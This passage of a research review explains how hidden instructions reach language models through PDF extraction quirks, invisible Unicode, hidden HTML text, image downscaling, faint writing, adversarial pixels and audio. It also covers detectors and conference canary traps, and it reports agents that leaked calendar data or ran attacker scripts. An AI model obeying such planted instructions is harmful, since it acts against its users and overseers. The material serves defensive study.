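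Extractors differ a good deal in which text they return. Murray found that the tool pdftotext ignored text in a switched-off layer, while ChatGPT received it. A developer who checks a document with one extractor therefore cannot assume another will return the same text.

A PDF can contain page comments and metadata such as the title, author and keywords. A function that extracts page text normally leaves these out. Instructions hidden in them can reach the model if an application adds them to the context, for example to help the model identify a document.

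Style rules in web pages and HTML emails can hide text by turning off its display, making it transparent, moving it off the screen or covering it with an image. An application that gives the model the raw HTML passes on all of this text, as well as comments, which browsers never display. A simple HTML-to-text converter usually drops the comments but keeps text hidden by style rules, because it does not apply the rules. If the application asks a browser for the visible text, the browser leaves out text whose display is turned off but may still return transparent or off-screen text.

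An email can also contain two versions of the same message, one in HTML and one in plain text for mail programs that cannot display HTML. The two need not match. If the mail program displays the HTML and the assistant reads the plain text, the sender can show the user one message and give the assistant another. Legitimate emails often contain hidden text too. For example, many newsletters begin with a hidden line that the inbox shows as a preview.

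Some Unicode characters are invisible. Zero-width characters control how neighbouring letters join or where a line may break. A separate block of "tag" characters contains an invisible counterpart for each basic Latin letter, digit and punctuation mark, so an attacker can use them to write an invisible message. These characters are part of the text, so they normally survive extraction, copying and pasting. Whether a model can interpret them depends on how it splits text into tokens and on its training. A developer can delete the tag characters with little harm to legitimate text, since they are now used mainly in a few flag emoji, but deleting every zero-width character would damage text in Persian and several Indian languages, as well as many other emoji.

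### What reaches commercial models

Liu and Ming also gave one-page PDFs to seven commercial services through their APIs, using the models available in March 2026. The PDFs contained planted false or altered content but no planted instructions. In one kind of test, the page gave one answer to a question and the extracted text gave another. Liu and Ming counted a technique as working on a service if the model used the planted content in at least one of ten attempts. The number of techniques that worked ranged from 12 of 25 on Gemini 3 to 21 on GPT-5.4, and most of those worked in at least eight of the ten attempts. When Liu and Ming removed the techniques from the files, none of 1,260 runs produced the planted content.

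A model trained to ignore instructions in documents is still vulnerable to this. It treats the extracted text as data and reports it faithfully, but that text differs from what the employee saw on the page. The experiment does not show how often a model would obey a hidden instruction, which depends on both the model and the extractor.

For false claims, the extraction software mattered more than the model. Three Anthropic models of different capability exposed the same 15 techniques, while GPT-5.4 exposed 21 through OpenAI's own interface and 17 through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Gemini's web chat exposed none in documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 when the altered page came at the end of a 120-page document. The service probably reads short documents as images and switches to text extraction for long ones, perhaps to save money. It does not tell the user about the switch. Ollama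 and LM Studio, two popular programs for running models on one's own computer, also put the altered text into the context, for 16 and 17 techniques respectively.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported that 17 research papers on arXiv contained hidden instructions for language models to give them good reviews. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. arXiv is a website where researchers post manuscripts before formal peer review, in which a journal or conference asks other researchers to judge a paper. Some reviewers give the paper to a language model.

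Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for the same phrases and found 18 papers with instructions in white or microscopic text. Ten asked only for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two asked for both. The other three contained a detailed review outline that listed strengths to praise and limited the weaknesses to small, easily fixed points. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, the journal *Nature* also found 18 papers, whose authors listed affiliations with 44 institutions in 11 countries. Nikkei had counted only the lead authors' institutions.

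Many of the instructions used identical wording, which suggests that authors copied them from one another. Smithsonian Magazine tentatively traces the practice to a social media post from the previous November in which Jonathan Lorraine, a researcher at the chip company Nvidia, discussed harsh reviews written by language models.

The authors disagreed about whether they had done anything wrong. The Decoder (2025) reports that a professor at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the practice unacceptable and said that one paper would be withdrawn. The response from Waseda University in Japan defended it as a reaction to reviewers who use AI. Lin is unconvinced by this defence because every instruction in the sample favoured the author, whereas an author who wanted only to catch such reviewers could have asked the model for something neutral or absurd.

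The 18 papers are a minimum because an author could hide an instruction in the version sent for review and delete it before posting the paper publicly. Lin's searches in July 2025 found no cases on four other preprint sites or in published, peer-reviewed papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (November 2026) later reported prompts for AI reviewers in published papers. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) describes a biomechanics paper that Taylor & Francis retracted after its authors confirmed that they had inserted such instructions.

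Whether the instructions worked depended on the model and on what the reviewer asked it to do. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the prompts from the arXiv papers and concluded that it might not be enough to mislead a model. Lin found that hidden prompts made no difference when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism, but also cited an experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. Differences between models may explain some of the disagreement. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a later review of the research, describes some models as highly vulnerable and others as considerably more resistant.

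An author may not need hidden text to influence an AI reviewer. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) reworded papers' abstracts without changing the science, which a scan for hidden text would not detect. The strongest version succeeded about 38% of the time. It raised ratings by 1.31 points out of 10 when Gemini 3 Flash was the reviewer and by 0.88 when GPT 5.4 Mini was. The rewording took about five minutes and cost a dollar per paper.

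### Conferences hide text of their own

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) responded in 2025 with a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that calls hidden requests for favourable reviews scientific misconduct. ICML had forbidden its reviewers to write reviews with language models, but it did not accept this as an excuse. It compared authors who hide such requests to people who offer a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to take one. ICML does permit hidden text meant to detect machine-written reviews.

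Conferences have enforced such rules. The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) quotes an anonymous author whose paper a major conference rejected without review because it contained a hidden prompt, although the conference's policies had not explicitly banned hidden prompts. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the same penalty for violations and lets the organisers share offenders' names with other conferences and journals that ask for them.

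ICML then used hidden text itself to check whether reviewers were following its rules on language models. For the 2026 conference, some reviewers agreed not to use language models, while others could use them for limited purposes. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* how they checked the first group. They made a list of 170,000 phrases, picked two at random for each submitted paper, and hid an instruction in the PDF telling a language model to include both in its review. The list gives about 14 billion possible pairs, so a person would almost never use the right pair by chance.

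The organisers found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, that broke the agreement. A person checked each one, partly to make sure the reviewer was not simply reporting the hidden text. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the reviewer responsible for each paper had broken the agreement. Agarwal and colleagues estimated a 0.0001 chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews they checked.

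The method mainly catches careless reviewers. The hidden text was publicly known for almost the whole review period, and a reviewer could remove it or edit the phrases out of the review. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, however, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. The instruction was only to include two harmless phrases, so the tests do not show how often models would follow requests to steal data or praise a bad paper.

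NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how Sören Auer, a computer scientist, found the hidden text when he converted a paper from PDF to Word. He rejected the paper because he thought its authors had put the text there, but reversed his decision after finding similar text in a second paper. Auer objects that the trap treats reviewers as suspects, while Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, says that researchers there strongly supported it. argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* predicts that reviewers will check for hidden text next time.

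Another conference, run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, uses language models openly. According to Lin, every paper submitted to its 2026 conference receives an AI-generated review, without a score, alongside the human reviews. This removes the need to catch reviewers who use AI, but it also guarantees that a model will read any text an author has hidden in a paper.

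### CrackedPDFs

*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) tested whether software can recognise a PDF with a hidden instruction before a language model reads it. The study did not give the files to any language-model application, so its scores measure detection, not how often each hiding technique would succeed as an attack.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian generated 4,983 one-page documents, such as invoices, memos, forms and course notes, from 14 templates with varied fonts and layouts. They then made copies with hidden instructions in text that was white, faint, tiny or not drawn at all, placed inside the page, near its margin or beyond its edge. Some copies used more elaborate techniques, such as splitting an instruction into fragments. The instructions included requests to reveal private data, misuse tools and distort summaries. The researchers used several text extractors, and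 text recognition on the rendered page, to check that each hidden instruction could be extracted but not seen.

The full set has 29,322 files, of which 9,774 contain an injection. The rest are clean originals or harmless variants of the same documents. Without the variants, a detector might learn to recognise any file that the benchmark's software had altered, whether or not it contained an injection. The benchmark also keeps all versions of a document together in either the training set or the test set, so a detector cannot do well by remembering a document from training.

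The test used 973 injected files and 1,946 harmless ones. Its main measure, F1, combines the share of injected files that a detector flags with the share of flagged files that are in fact injected. A perfect detector scores 1, while one that flags every file scores 0.5 on this test.

| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard, Meta's classifier for suspicious text | 0.390 |
| Fixed rules | 0.623 |
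| Logistic regression on the file's structure | 0.502 |
| XGBoost, a decision-tree method, on the file's structure | 0.651 |
| Hybrid of structure and cleaned text | 0.960 |
| Word frequencies in the extracted text | 1.000 |

The word-frequency detector's perfect score is misleading because the detector relied partly on artificial phrases, including a fixed marker that the researchers had put around each hidden instruction to check their files. They removed such clues from the text they gave the hybrid detector, which found 971 of the 973 injected files and raised 78 false alarms. When Thienpreecha and Subramanian shuffled the labels and retrained the hybrid detector, its F1 fell to 0.500, as expected if it had originally learned real features of the injections.

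A further comparison paired each injected file with a harmless variant of the same document. The hybrid gave the injected file the higher score in all 973 pairs, but its yes-or-no decisions were right only 95.9% of the time. Together with the earlier totals, this implies that nearly all the false alarms came from the harmless variants, about 8% of which it flagged. The false-alarm rate in a real mailbox would therefore depend heavily on how many legitimate documents resemble those variants.

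Thienpreecha and Subramanian argue that a detector should examine a PDF before text extraction removes the evidence. Their results support this less strongly than the hybrid detector's score suggests. PromptGuard, which received only extracted text, missed three quarters of the injected files, but logistic regression on structure alone did barely better than flagging every file. They report no score for a detector trained on the cleaned text alone, so it is hard to tell how much the structural evidence added.

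The hybrid also had trouble with some techniques missing from its training, such as acrostics, which spell out a message with selected letters of other text. With acrostics, it ranked the injected file above its harmless counterpart in only 42.4% of pairs, worse than guessing. All the documents were artificial, and the tests did not include scans or attackers who adapt to the detector.

### Comparing the text with the page

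Murray's program PhantomLint checks whether a document's extracted text matches its appearance. It searches each block of text for phrases that resemble known prompts. When it finds one, it makes an image of that part of the page, reads the image with optical character recognition (OCR), and lists any words that OCR did not find. It raises an alarm if the missing words overlap with the suspicious phrase. The comparison does not depend on how the text was hidden, and PhantomLint detected every technique Murray tried in 26 artificial PDFs and web pages.

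PhantomLint raised three alarms on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, all false, for a rate of about 0.09%. It also found the hidden prompt in each of 113 real documents, most of them CVs and preprints. But Murray had found those documents by searching the web for common prompt phrases, several of which are on PhantomLint's default list, so the result is weak evidence that it would recognise new wording. A false delivery date in white text might not trigger the comparison, because it does not resemble an instruction.

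Processing the ICML papers took an average of 68 seconds each on a laptop, so 10,000 papers would take about eight days on one machine. Liu and Ming's faster method examines the PDF's internal structure without making images. It takes under 0.3 seconds per paper, compared with more than 20 seconds for rendering and OCR on the same computer. Its rules detected all 25 techniques they were designed for.

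The scanner is faster but raises more false alarms. It flagged unusual font data in 6.81% of 4,722 academic papers. Liu and Ming inspected a random sample of 30 flagged papers and found nothing malicious, only fonts that common typesetting software produces without a character table. The scanner's rules for hidden text flagged 0.11% of the papers. Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner to choose which files to compare with their rendered pages, and advise against blocking a file on the scanner's result alone. The scanner does not cover invisible Unicode characters or metadata, so a developer has to check for those separately.

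Some extractors try to remove hidden text. OpenDataLoader has such filters, yet it still passed on altered text for 11 of Liu and Ming's 25 techniques. It removed some tiny text and switched-off layers but left false character tables and changes in word order in place.

A more thorough defence is to discard the extracted text and let the model read only images of the pages. This removes text that the page does not show, including false character tables and invisible characters, as long as the application does it for every page. Gemini's behaviour on the 120-page document shows why every page matters. Reading images costs more than extracting text, and more with each page. OCR can also misread words or pick up text that people miss. Murray's OCR software could read almost-white letters on a white page, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR. An application that reads pages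 as images is also still exposed to instructions inside the pictures on those pages.

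## How can an image carry instructions?

A multimodal model, which takes images as well as text, can read the text in a picture and may follow instructions written there. An attacker can write an instruction openly, write it too faintly for people to notice, or hide it so that it appears only when the application shrinks the picture. An attacker can also steer the model without using text, by computing small changes to the pixels. In the mail assistant example, the supplier might send its quotation as a photograph instead of a PDF.

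### From pixels to the context

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. A language model first turns every text token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. To combine a picture with text, a multimodal model needs vectors of the same kind for the picture. A second neural network, the image encoder, computes them.

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, describe how this works in LLaVA, an early open model. The encoder cuts the picture into square patches and computes vectors that represent what the patches show. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, gives 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. LLaVA then multiplies the vectors by a matrix to make them the same size as text vectors. In symbols,

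reply = model( text vectors ‖ image vectors )

where ‖ means that the two lists are joined end to end. The model predicts each token of its reply from the joined list, so the photograph is as much a part of the context as the employee's request.

A text filter cannot check a sentence in a photograph, because the encoder turns the pixels into vectors without producing any characters. If the employee types "Summarise this quotation" and attaches the photograph, the filter receives only the harmless request. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), a study of theft from document stores through images, points out that the usual defences against prompt injection look for instructions or improbable wording in text and do not examine the pixels.

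Image attacks differ in how much the attacker must know about the model. The two main kinds are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only send inputs and look at the replies. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists image attacks of both kinds.

### Text in the picture

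In 2023, Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried writing an instruction on a picture, but it did not work on two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, probably because those models were poor at reading text in pictures. Newer models read it well. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) tested 12 instructions written in bright purple across photographs, and the success rate ranged from 73% to 100% depending on the wording. But the instructions in that test did not have to compete with any other request from the user.

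The writing can also be too faint for people to notice. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes such an attack on Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which has a built-in assistant that users could ask about screenshots of web pages. Chaikin and Sahib put instructions in pale blue on a yellow background, and the assistant followed them and used the browser's tools. They think Comet extracts the text with OCR and passes it on without separating it from the user's question, but could not confirm this because Comet's code is not public. In another browser, Fellou, faint text was less effective, but plainly visible text on a web page could redirect the assistant when the user had only asked it to open the page.

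Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. They published their findings in October 2025, 20 days after reporting the Comet flaw to Perplexity. They give demonstrations but no success rates.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Repeat-After-Me*, ran a harder test on commercial models from the first half of 2026. They took 100 scanned documents, each with an ordinary question from a user, and added one line of text at the top of each scan. The model had a tool and was told to call it only if the user's request required it. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the tool the attacker wanted, with exactly the right arguments and in a format that would run.

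Chen and colleagues suspected that models treat writing in a picture as something to report rather than obey. Their line therefore contains the output the attacker wants and asks the model to begin its reply with it, instead of arguing for a new task. The model can do this and still answer the user's question. If the first wording fails, another language model writes 32 variations, a judge model scores the replies, and the best variation becomes the starting point for the next round. The search lasts up to 50 rounds, or 1,600 attempts per document.

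The table gives the share of documents on which each attack produced the exact tool call.

| Attack | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written instruction | 9% | 0% | 18% |
| Line with the wanted output, first wording | 6% | 4% | 32% |
| Line with the wanted output, after the search | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| The same line, nearly the colour of the page | 0% | 0% | 77% |

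Most of the successful attacks on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came from the search. When the search succeeded on Claude, it took a median of 17 rounds, compared with one on Gemini. A developer who tested GPT-5.5 or Claude with only a handful of fixed phrases would have concluded that the model was nearly safe.

The last row shows that hiding the text from people can also make the attack fail. On GPT-5.5 and Claude, the attacker could not write a line that was both faint enough for the user to miss and clear enough to work. Gemini obeyed the faint line almost as often as the clear one. Small type had a similar effect. When the text was 8 pixels high, the success rate fell to 5% on GPT-5.5 and 7% on Claude but was still 76% on Gemini.

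In a second test, the system prompt contained invented personal details and an instruction not to reveal them. The attack extracted the chosen detail in at least 90% of cases on all three models. However, the detail appeared in the reply to the user, so an attacker would also need a way to get it from there.

This attack requires no knowledge of the model's internals, and it transfers to some extent. Lines developed on Claude Opus 4.7 produced the tool call in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini. An attacker who does not know the user's question can develop the line on a different document with a different question, then use it on the user's document. Lines reused this way succeeded in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini.

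Chen and colleagues also attacked a simulated version of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, connected to the chat service Discord. The agent's instructions included repeated warnings about prompt injection. Text messages alone made it overwrite one of its settings files in 32% of cases with Gemini and never with GPT-5.5. Adding an image to the text raised the success rate to 100% with Gemini and 90% with GPT-5.5. They also tried one such pair of text and image on a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini. The agent changed the file and, after a further message, ran the attacker's script.

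In the document tests, the image was part of the user's message. Chen and colleagues expect less success when the image arrives as a tool result, because providers train models to give tool results less authority. They did not test this. A mail assistant that fetches attachments with a tool might therefore be safer than one that has the employee paste in the photograph.

An attacker can also place a written instruction in the user's surroundings instead of supplying a file. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) covers this attack on wearable devices with cameras, such as smart glasses. Among the 12 models tested on digital images of such scenes, the larger ones were generally more vulnerable. This may be because larger models are better at reading the text, in which case improving a model's vision would make the problem worse.

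### Text that appears when the image shrinks

Applications often shrink large pictures before giving them to a model. An attacker can therefore prepare a picture that looks harmless at full size but contains a readable instruction when it is shrunk. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) describes the attacker's task as finding the smallest change Δ to a picture S such that S + Δ still looks like S but shrinks to a different picture T.

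Suppose the supplier's photograph is 4,000 by 3,000 pixels and the application reduces it to 1,000 by 750, so that every block of 4 by 4 pixels becomes one pixel. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour sampling, copies one pixel from each block and discards the other 15. An attacker can therefore determine the entire reduced image by setting only one in 16 of the original's pixels.

The change can be hard to notice at full size. If the attacker makes the copied pixel 160 levels brighter and leaves the other 15 alone, the block is only 10 levels brighter on average (160/16). In the small picture, the same point is 160 levels brighter, which is enough to form clear letters on a dark background.

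Bilinear sampling instead takes a weighted average of the four pixels nearest the sampling point. Bicubic sampling uses the nearest 16, giving the most weight to the closest and small negative weights to some of the others. The table shows the weights for this fourfold reduction, calculated with the formulas in OpenCV, a common image library. The last column shows how much brighter a block must become on average to make its pixel in the small picture 160 levels brighter, if the attacker changes only the pixels with the greatest weight.

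| Method | Weights within a block of 16 pixels | Average change to the block |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | One pixel has all the weight | 10 levels |
| Bilinear | The middle four have 0.25 each | 40 levels |
| Bicubic | The middle four have about 0.35 each, and the rest between −0.06 and 0.01 | 28 levels |
| Average of the whole block | All 16 have 0.0625 each | 160 levels |

Bicubic sampling uses more pixels than bilinear, but it is easier to attack here because it gives more weight to the middle four pixels. Averaging the whole block removes the attacker's advantage, because the attacker then has to change the block as much as the small picture changes. Libraries call this kind of smoothing anti-aliasing. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found that scaling attacks almost always work on unprotected software and that anti-aliasing prevents them with little loss of accuracy.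 At the time, two of the most popular libraries, OpenCV and TensorFlow, left it off by default.

The weakness was still present in commercial products five years later. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits used it against Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent. The user gave the agent a harmless-looking picture, but the shrunken copy contained an instruction, and the agent sent the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address through Zapier, a service that connects applications. The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the AI service Genspark and Vertex AI Studio, Google's workspace for developers. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size picture while the model received the small one. Trail of Bits gives no success rates.

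This attack requires knowing how the application shrinks pictures (the method, library and final size), but not the model's weights. Trail of Bits worked out these settings by sending test patterns and studying how they were distorted. A picture made for one scaling method may fail with another. Any model that receives the same small picture can read the same text, although it may still refuse to follow it.

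Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, report success rates of 87% and 91% for a version that adjusts the picture after each reply from the model. This evidence is weak because they tested only 20 images on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their numbers are inconsistent. Their abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%. For the simpler of their two search methods, they report an average of 23 rounds of adjustment but only about 12 calls to the model per attempt, although each round requires a call.

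In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used a different principle that averaging does not defeat. An image generator works the letters into a busy texture, such as foliage or woven cloth, as broad areas of light and dark. The fine detail obscures the letters at full size, but shrinking the picture removes that detail and makes the letters readable.

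They made 300 of these pictures, selecting the training examples with one open model, and tested them on four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. An attack counted as successful if the model did not report the hidden text at 512 by 512 pixels but did after the picture was shrunk. At 64 by 64 pixels, the average success rate was 58.75%, so the pictures transferred well to the commercial models. The rate fell to 17.68% at 128 by 128, the same fourfold reduction as in the supplier's photograph, and to 5.60% at 336 by 336. Few applications are likely to shrink a document to 64 by 64 pixels, because ordinary text would be unreadable at that size.

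These figures measure how often a model read the text. Zhao and colleagues also placed the pictures on web pages used by agents. Gemini 3 Flash took an action that served the attacker in 4.00% of cases and GPT-4o in 3.67%, against 2.33% and 1.67% with the comparison pictures. Most of the agents that noticed the hidden instruction therefore did not act on it.

### Small pixel changes that steer the model

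The third method does not need readable text at all. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced it for planted instructions in 2023, for both pictures and sound recordings. The attacker chooses a reply y and looks for a change δ to the picture that minimises

L( model( text, picture + δ ), y )

where L is large when y is an unlikely reply and small when it is a likely one. With the model's weights, the attacker can calculate for each pixel whether making it slightly brighter or darker would bring the model closer to y. The attacker changes all the pixels a little in the right direction and repeats this many times. The user's question is unknown, so the attacker uses a likely one, such as a request to describe the picture.

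Bagdasaryan and colleagues could not get a simpler method to work, which was to give the picture the same vectors as a written instruction. The image encoder and the text part of the model are trained separately, and pictures do not produce vectors close to those of text. Copying the vectors would also have erased what the picture showed, so the model could no longer have answered questions about it.

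Bagdasaryan and colleagues altered a picture so that LLaVA talked like a pirate while still describing the picture correctly. The pixel changes made the model state the attacker's instruction in its first reply, where the user could read it. The model kept following the instruction because that reply stayed in the conversation. The examples prove that the attack is possible, but the researchers gave no success rates and set no limit on how much the picture could change.

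*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) describes an attack that works without the visible first reply. Its images change how the model answers without making it repeat a fixed sentence. MiniGPT-4, a small open model, refused a written request to talk like a certain character but complied when it received an image whose altered pixels carried the same instruction.

All of this requires the weights, which anyone can download for an open model. To attack a closed model, the attacker has to compute the changes on open models and hope that they also work on the closed one. In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) did this with three open image encoders and changed no pixel by more than 16 levels. They tried to make models give a fixed wrong answer, such as "None of the above", to questions about a picture. This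 worked in 58% of cases on GPT-5, 79% on Gemini 2.5 and 2% on Claude 4.5.

Their results for longer output are weaker than the success rates suggest. When the target was a sentence in a picture's caption, the success rate on GPT-5 was 53%, but a reply counted as a success if a judge model rated its similarity to the target above 0.3. The average rating over all attempts was 0.249, so the successful replies averaged at most 0.47. The method also relies partly on text in the picture, in the form of very faint writing. Without the writing, success at captioning fell from 74% to 54% on GPT-4o.

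Chen and colleagues tried the same method in their tool-call test. It never worked on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and it worked in 10% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also built their own attack from three small open models, with no limit on the pixel changes, and it failed every time. They attribute these results to the number of possible replies. A model that chooses among 100,000 tokens can produce 10⁵⁰ replies of ten tokens, and a tool call has to match one particular reply exactly. Pixel changes computed on one model may bring another model's output closer to that reply without producing it exactly.

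The two sets of results are compatible. Computed changes to an image can transfer well enough to alter a short answer on some closed models, which matters if someone relies on the answer. Text in the picture currently works far better for making a closed model take a specific action.

### Checking the picture before the model reads it

Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures. If an application has to shrink them, it should show the user the picture that the model receives. The mail assistant would then display the supplier's photograph, including the hidden instruction, at 1,000 by 750 pixels.

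A preview helps only if somebody looks at it, and nobody has the chance when an agent takes dozens of screenshots on its own. The preview has to show the image after the last downscaling, which may happen on the servers of the company that runs the model. It also does little against faint writing and computed pixel changes, which are meant to be invisible to people even in the image the model receives.

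Software can do part of this comparison. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes a test that shrinks a picture, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. The result differs from the original much more than usual if a few pixels hide a second picture. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, ScaleGuard, that reads text in the full picture and in nine smaller versions, and rejects the picture if the smaller versions consistently show text that the full one does not. It reduced the success rate of their attack from 61.4% to 24.3%. When they retrained the attack to evade the detector, its success rate was 42.5% without ScaleGuard and 15.0% with it. ScaleGuard rejected none of the 110 harmless pictures, but it has to examine ten versions of every picture, and they did not measure how much delay this adds. In the same study, ordinary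 processing, including averaging, blurring and compression, barely changed the attack's success rate.

A developer can use OCR to extract text from an image so that a text filter can check it. Chen and colleagues tested several defences against the lines they had already developed. The figures are again the share of cases in which the model made the attacker's tool call.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
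|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Instruction to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution and enlarging again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Extracted text with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Extracted text marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

In the last two rows, the model received both the picture and the extracted text, so it could still read the attacker's line in the picture. That may explain why removing the line from the text helped so little. Giving the model only the extracted text would stop it from reading the line in the picture and would also keep out computed pixel changes, but the assistant could then no longer describe a photograph or read a chart.

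No defence in the table worked well on all three models, and the attacker in these tests had not adapted to any of the defences. An attacker who did adapt might get past blurring, which protected GPT-5.5 best, by making the writing larger or bolder. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* reports that adding noise to a picture partly protects against some computed pixel changes, but that finding comes from older image classifiers.

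Trail of Bits considers limiting what the agent can do a stronger defence than any check on the image. Text in an image should not be able to start a sensitive tool call unless the user confirms it. The theft of calendar data through the Gemini CLI relied on a default Zapier configuration that approved every tool call automatically.

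## How can sound carry instructions?

An application that accepts sound can take instructions from any voice in it, including an attacker's. The attacker can speak the instructions aloud in a recording, meeting or video, or add a computed disturbance to the audio that steers the model without adding any words a listener could hear. In the mail assistant example, the supplier might send its quotation as a voice message.

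### From sound to the context

In the transcription design, a speech recogniser turns the voice message into text, and the application passes the text to a language model. In the direct design, a multimodal model takes the sound itself as input. As with pictures, an encoder computes vectors, one for each short piece of sound. Some models combine these vectors with the text vectors, while others replace each sound vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, so the sound becomes a series of tokens.

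The direct design is faster and keeps information that a transcript loses, such as tone of voice. However, Jain, Shukla and colleagues (2025) found in *VoiceAgentBench* that transcription pipelines outperformed direct models on tasks that involve using tools.

| What the attacker controls | Transcription design | Direct design |
|---|---|---|
| Audible speech | The words enter the context as text | The words enter the context as sound |
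| Computed disturbance | It has to change the transcript | It can target the model's reply |
| The transcript | Instructions can go straight into the text | There may be no transcript |
| The speech software | A tampered recogniser can add instructions | An attacker would have to tamper with the model |

A text filter can check a transcript, but the direct design gives it no text to check. Even a transcript may not show who spoke, so the supplier's words can look like the employee's. In its transcription design, *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, tells the model to treat garbled input as a probable recognition error and ask for clarification. That would not stop a clearly spoken instruction, which is transcribed as a normal sentence.

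The attacks in the last two rows of the table need no hostile sound. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes attacks through modified transcripts of YouTube videos. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), researchers trained a speech recogniser to add a bank-transfer instruction to the transcript whenever a particular person spoke, and an otherwise normal agent acted on the instruction. The victim's ordinary speech set off the attack, but the attacker had to alter the recogniser beforehand.

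### Speech that people can hear

In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) mixed a synthetic voice into video soundtracks and left the pictures unchanged. On WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos, the voice repeatedly said that a particular wrong option was the answer. Gemini 3.7 Flash chose that option 43.4% of the time, compared with 9.5% without the voice. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 10.0% to 32.2%.

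The effect was much smaller when the voice named a wrong object and the model was asked what the video showed. In that case, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the attacker's answer only 0.8% of the time. These tests measure whether a false statement changes an answer, not whether a model obeys a command. False statements can still do harm, since a voice describing harmful videos as safe reduced the detection of harmful content by about 18%.

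Making the voice hard to notice weakened the attack. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model, speech that most people in a listening study missed raised the rate only from 18.3% to 25.1%. Speech at the normal attack volume raised it to 60.6%.

In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed an attacker's spoken commands with a user's spoken request and recorded which simulated tools the agent called. Across 11 models, commands in a foreign language succeeded 72% of the time, sped-up commands 42% and whispered ones 6%. Averaged over ten kinds of attack, attacks succeeded 69% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 27% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite was not necessarily safer, since it completed only 42% of ordinary requests without an attack.

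The attacks also reduced the share of user requests that the agents completed correctly from 76% to 25%, so users would often have reason to suspect that something was wrong.

### A disturbance disguised as an echo

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) develops Bagdasaryan and colleagues' 2023 method of computed changes into a systematic audio attack called AudioHijack. The attacker controls only the recording that the user gives the model, and neither knows nor can change the user's typed or spoken request. The attacker also needs the weights of the model or of a closely related one.

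As in the 2023 method, the attacker searches for a change that makes a chosen reply likely, such as one agreeing to search the web or send an email. Once the model has begun that reply, it may treat the task as the user's and call the tool. The search minimises

L( model( recording, request ), chosen reply ) + α · E + β · max( κ − W, 0 )

where L is large when the chosen reply is unlikely, E measures how unnatural the change is, and W is the attention that the model pays to the recording. The constants α and β set the importance of the second and third terms.

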